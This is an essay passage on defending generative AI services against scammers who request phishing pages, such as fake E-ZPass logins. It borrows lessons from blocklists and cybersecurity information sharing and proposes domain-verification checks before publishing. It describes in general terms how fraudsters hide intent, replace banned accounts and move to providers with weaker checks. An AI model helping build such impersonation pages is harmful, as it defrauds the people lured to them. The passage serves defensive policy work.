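The best argument for learning from blocklists is that criminals respond to them and to AI developers' defences in similar ways. They hide their purpose, replace whatever they lose and move to companies with weaker checks. Evidence-backed reports, shared data and investigations of whole campaigns can help to find fraudulent accounts as well as fraudulent pages. The Frontier Model Forum recommends learning from cybersecurity because information sharing about threats is more mature in that field. OpenAI argues that companies need to share what they learn because scammers change their behaviour after a ban.

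Tris Simondsen, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security, raised the main objection. A request to Gemini for an E-ZPass login page may be worded identically whether it comes from a legitimate New York state developer or a scammer. The model has only that request to go on, whereas a blocklist's operator can compare the live page's domain with E-ZPass's real one. Simondsen concludes that a generative model can never be relied on to police itself.

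The objection is convincing for a single request, but the company can collect evidence that the model doesn't have. A site builder could let anyone draft an E-ZPass page, then refuse to publish it until the customer proved control of E-ZPass's own domain by adding a code to the domain's settings. A real contractor could ask E-ZPass to add the code, which a scammer couldn't get done. The builder would have to check again after every edit, in case someone published a plain form and added the logo later. A developer that only returns code can't ask for proof this way because it has no publishing step. It can look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but it will still give some scammers the same plain login form it gives honest customers.
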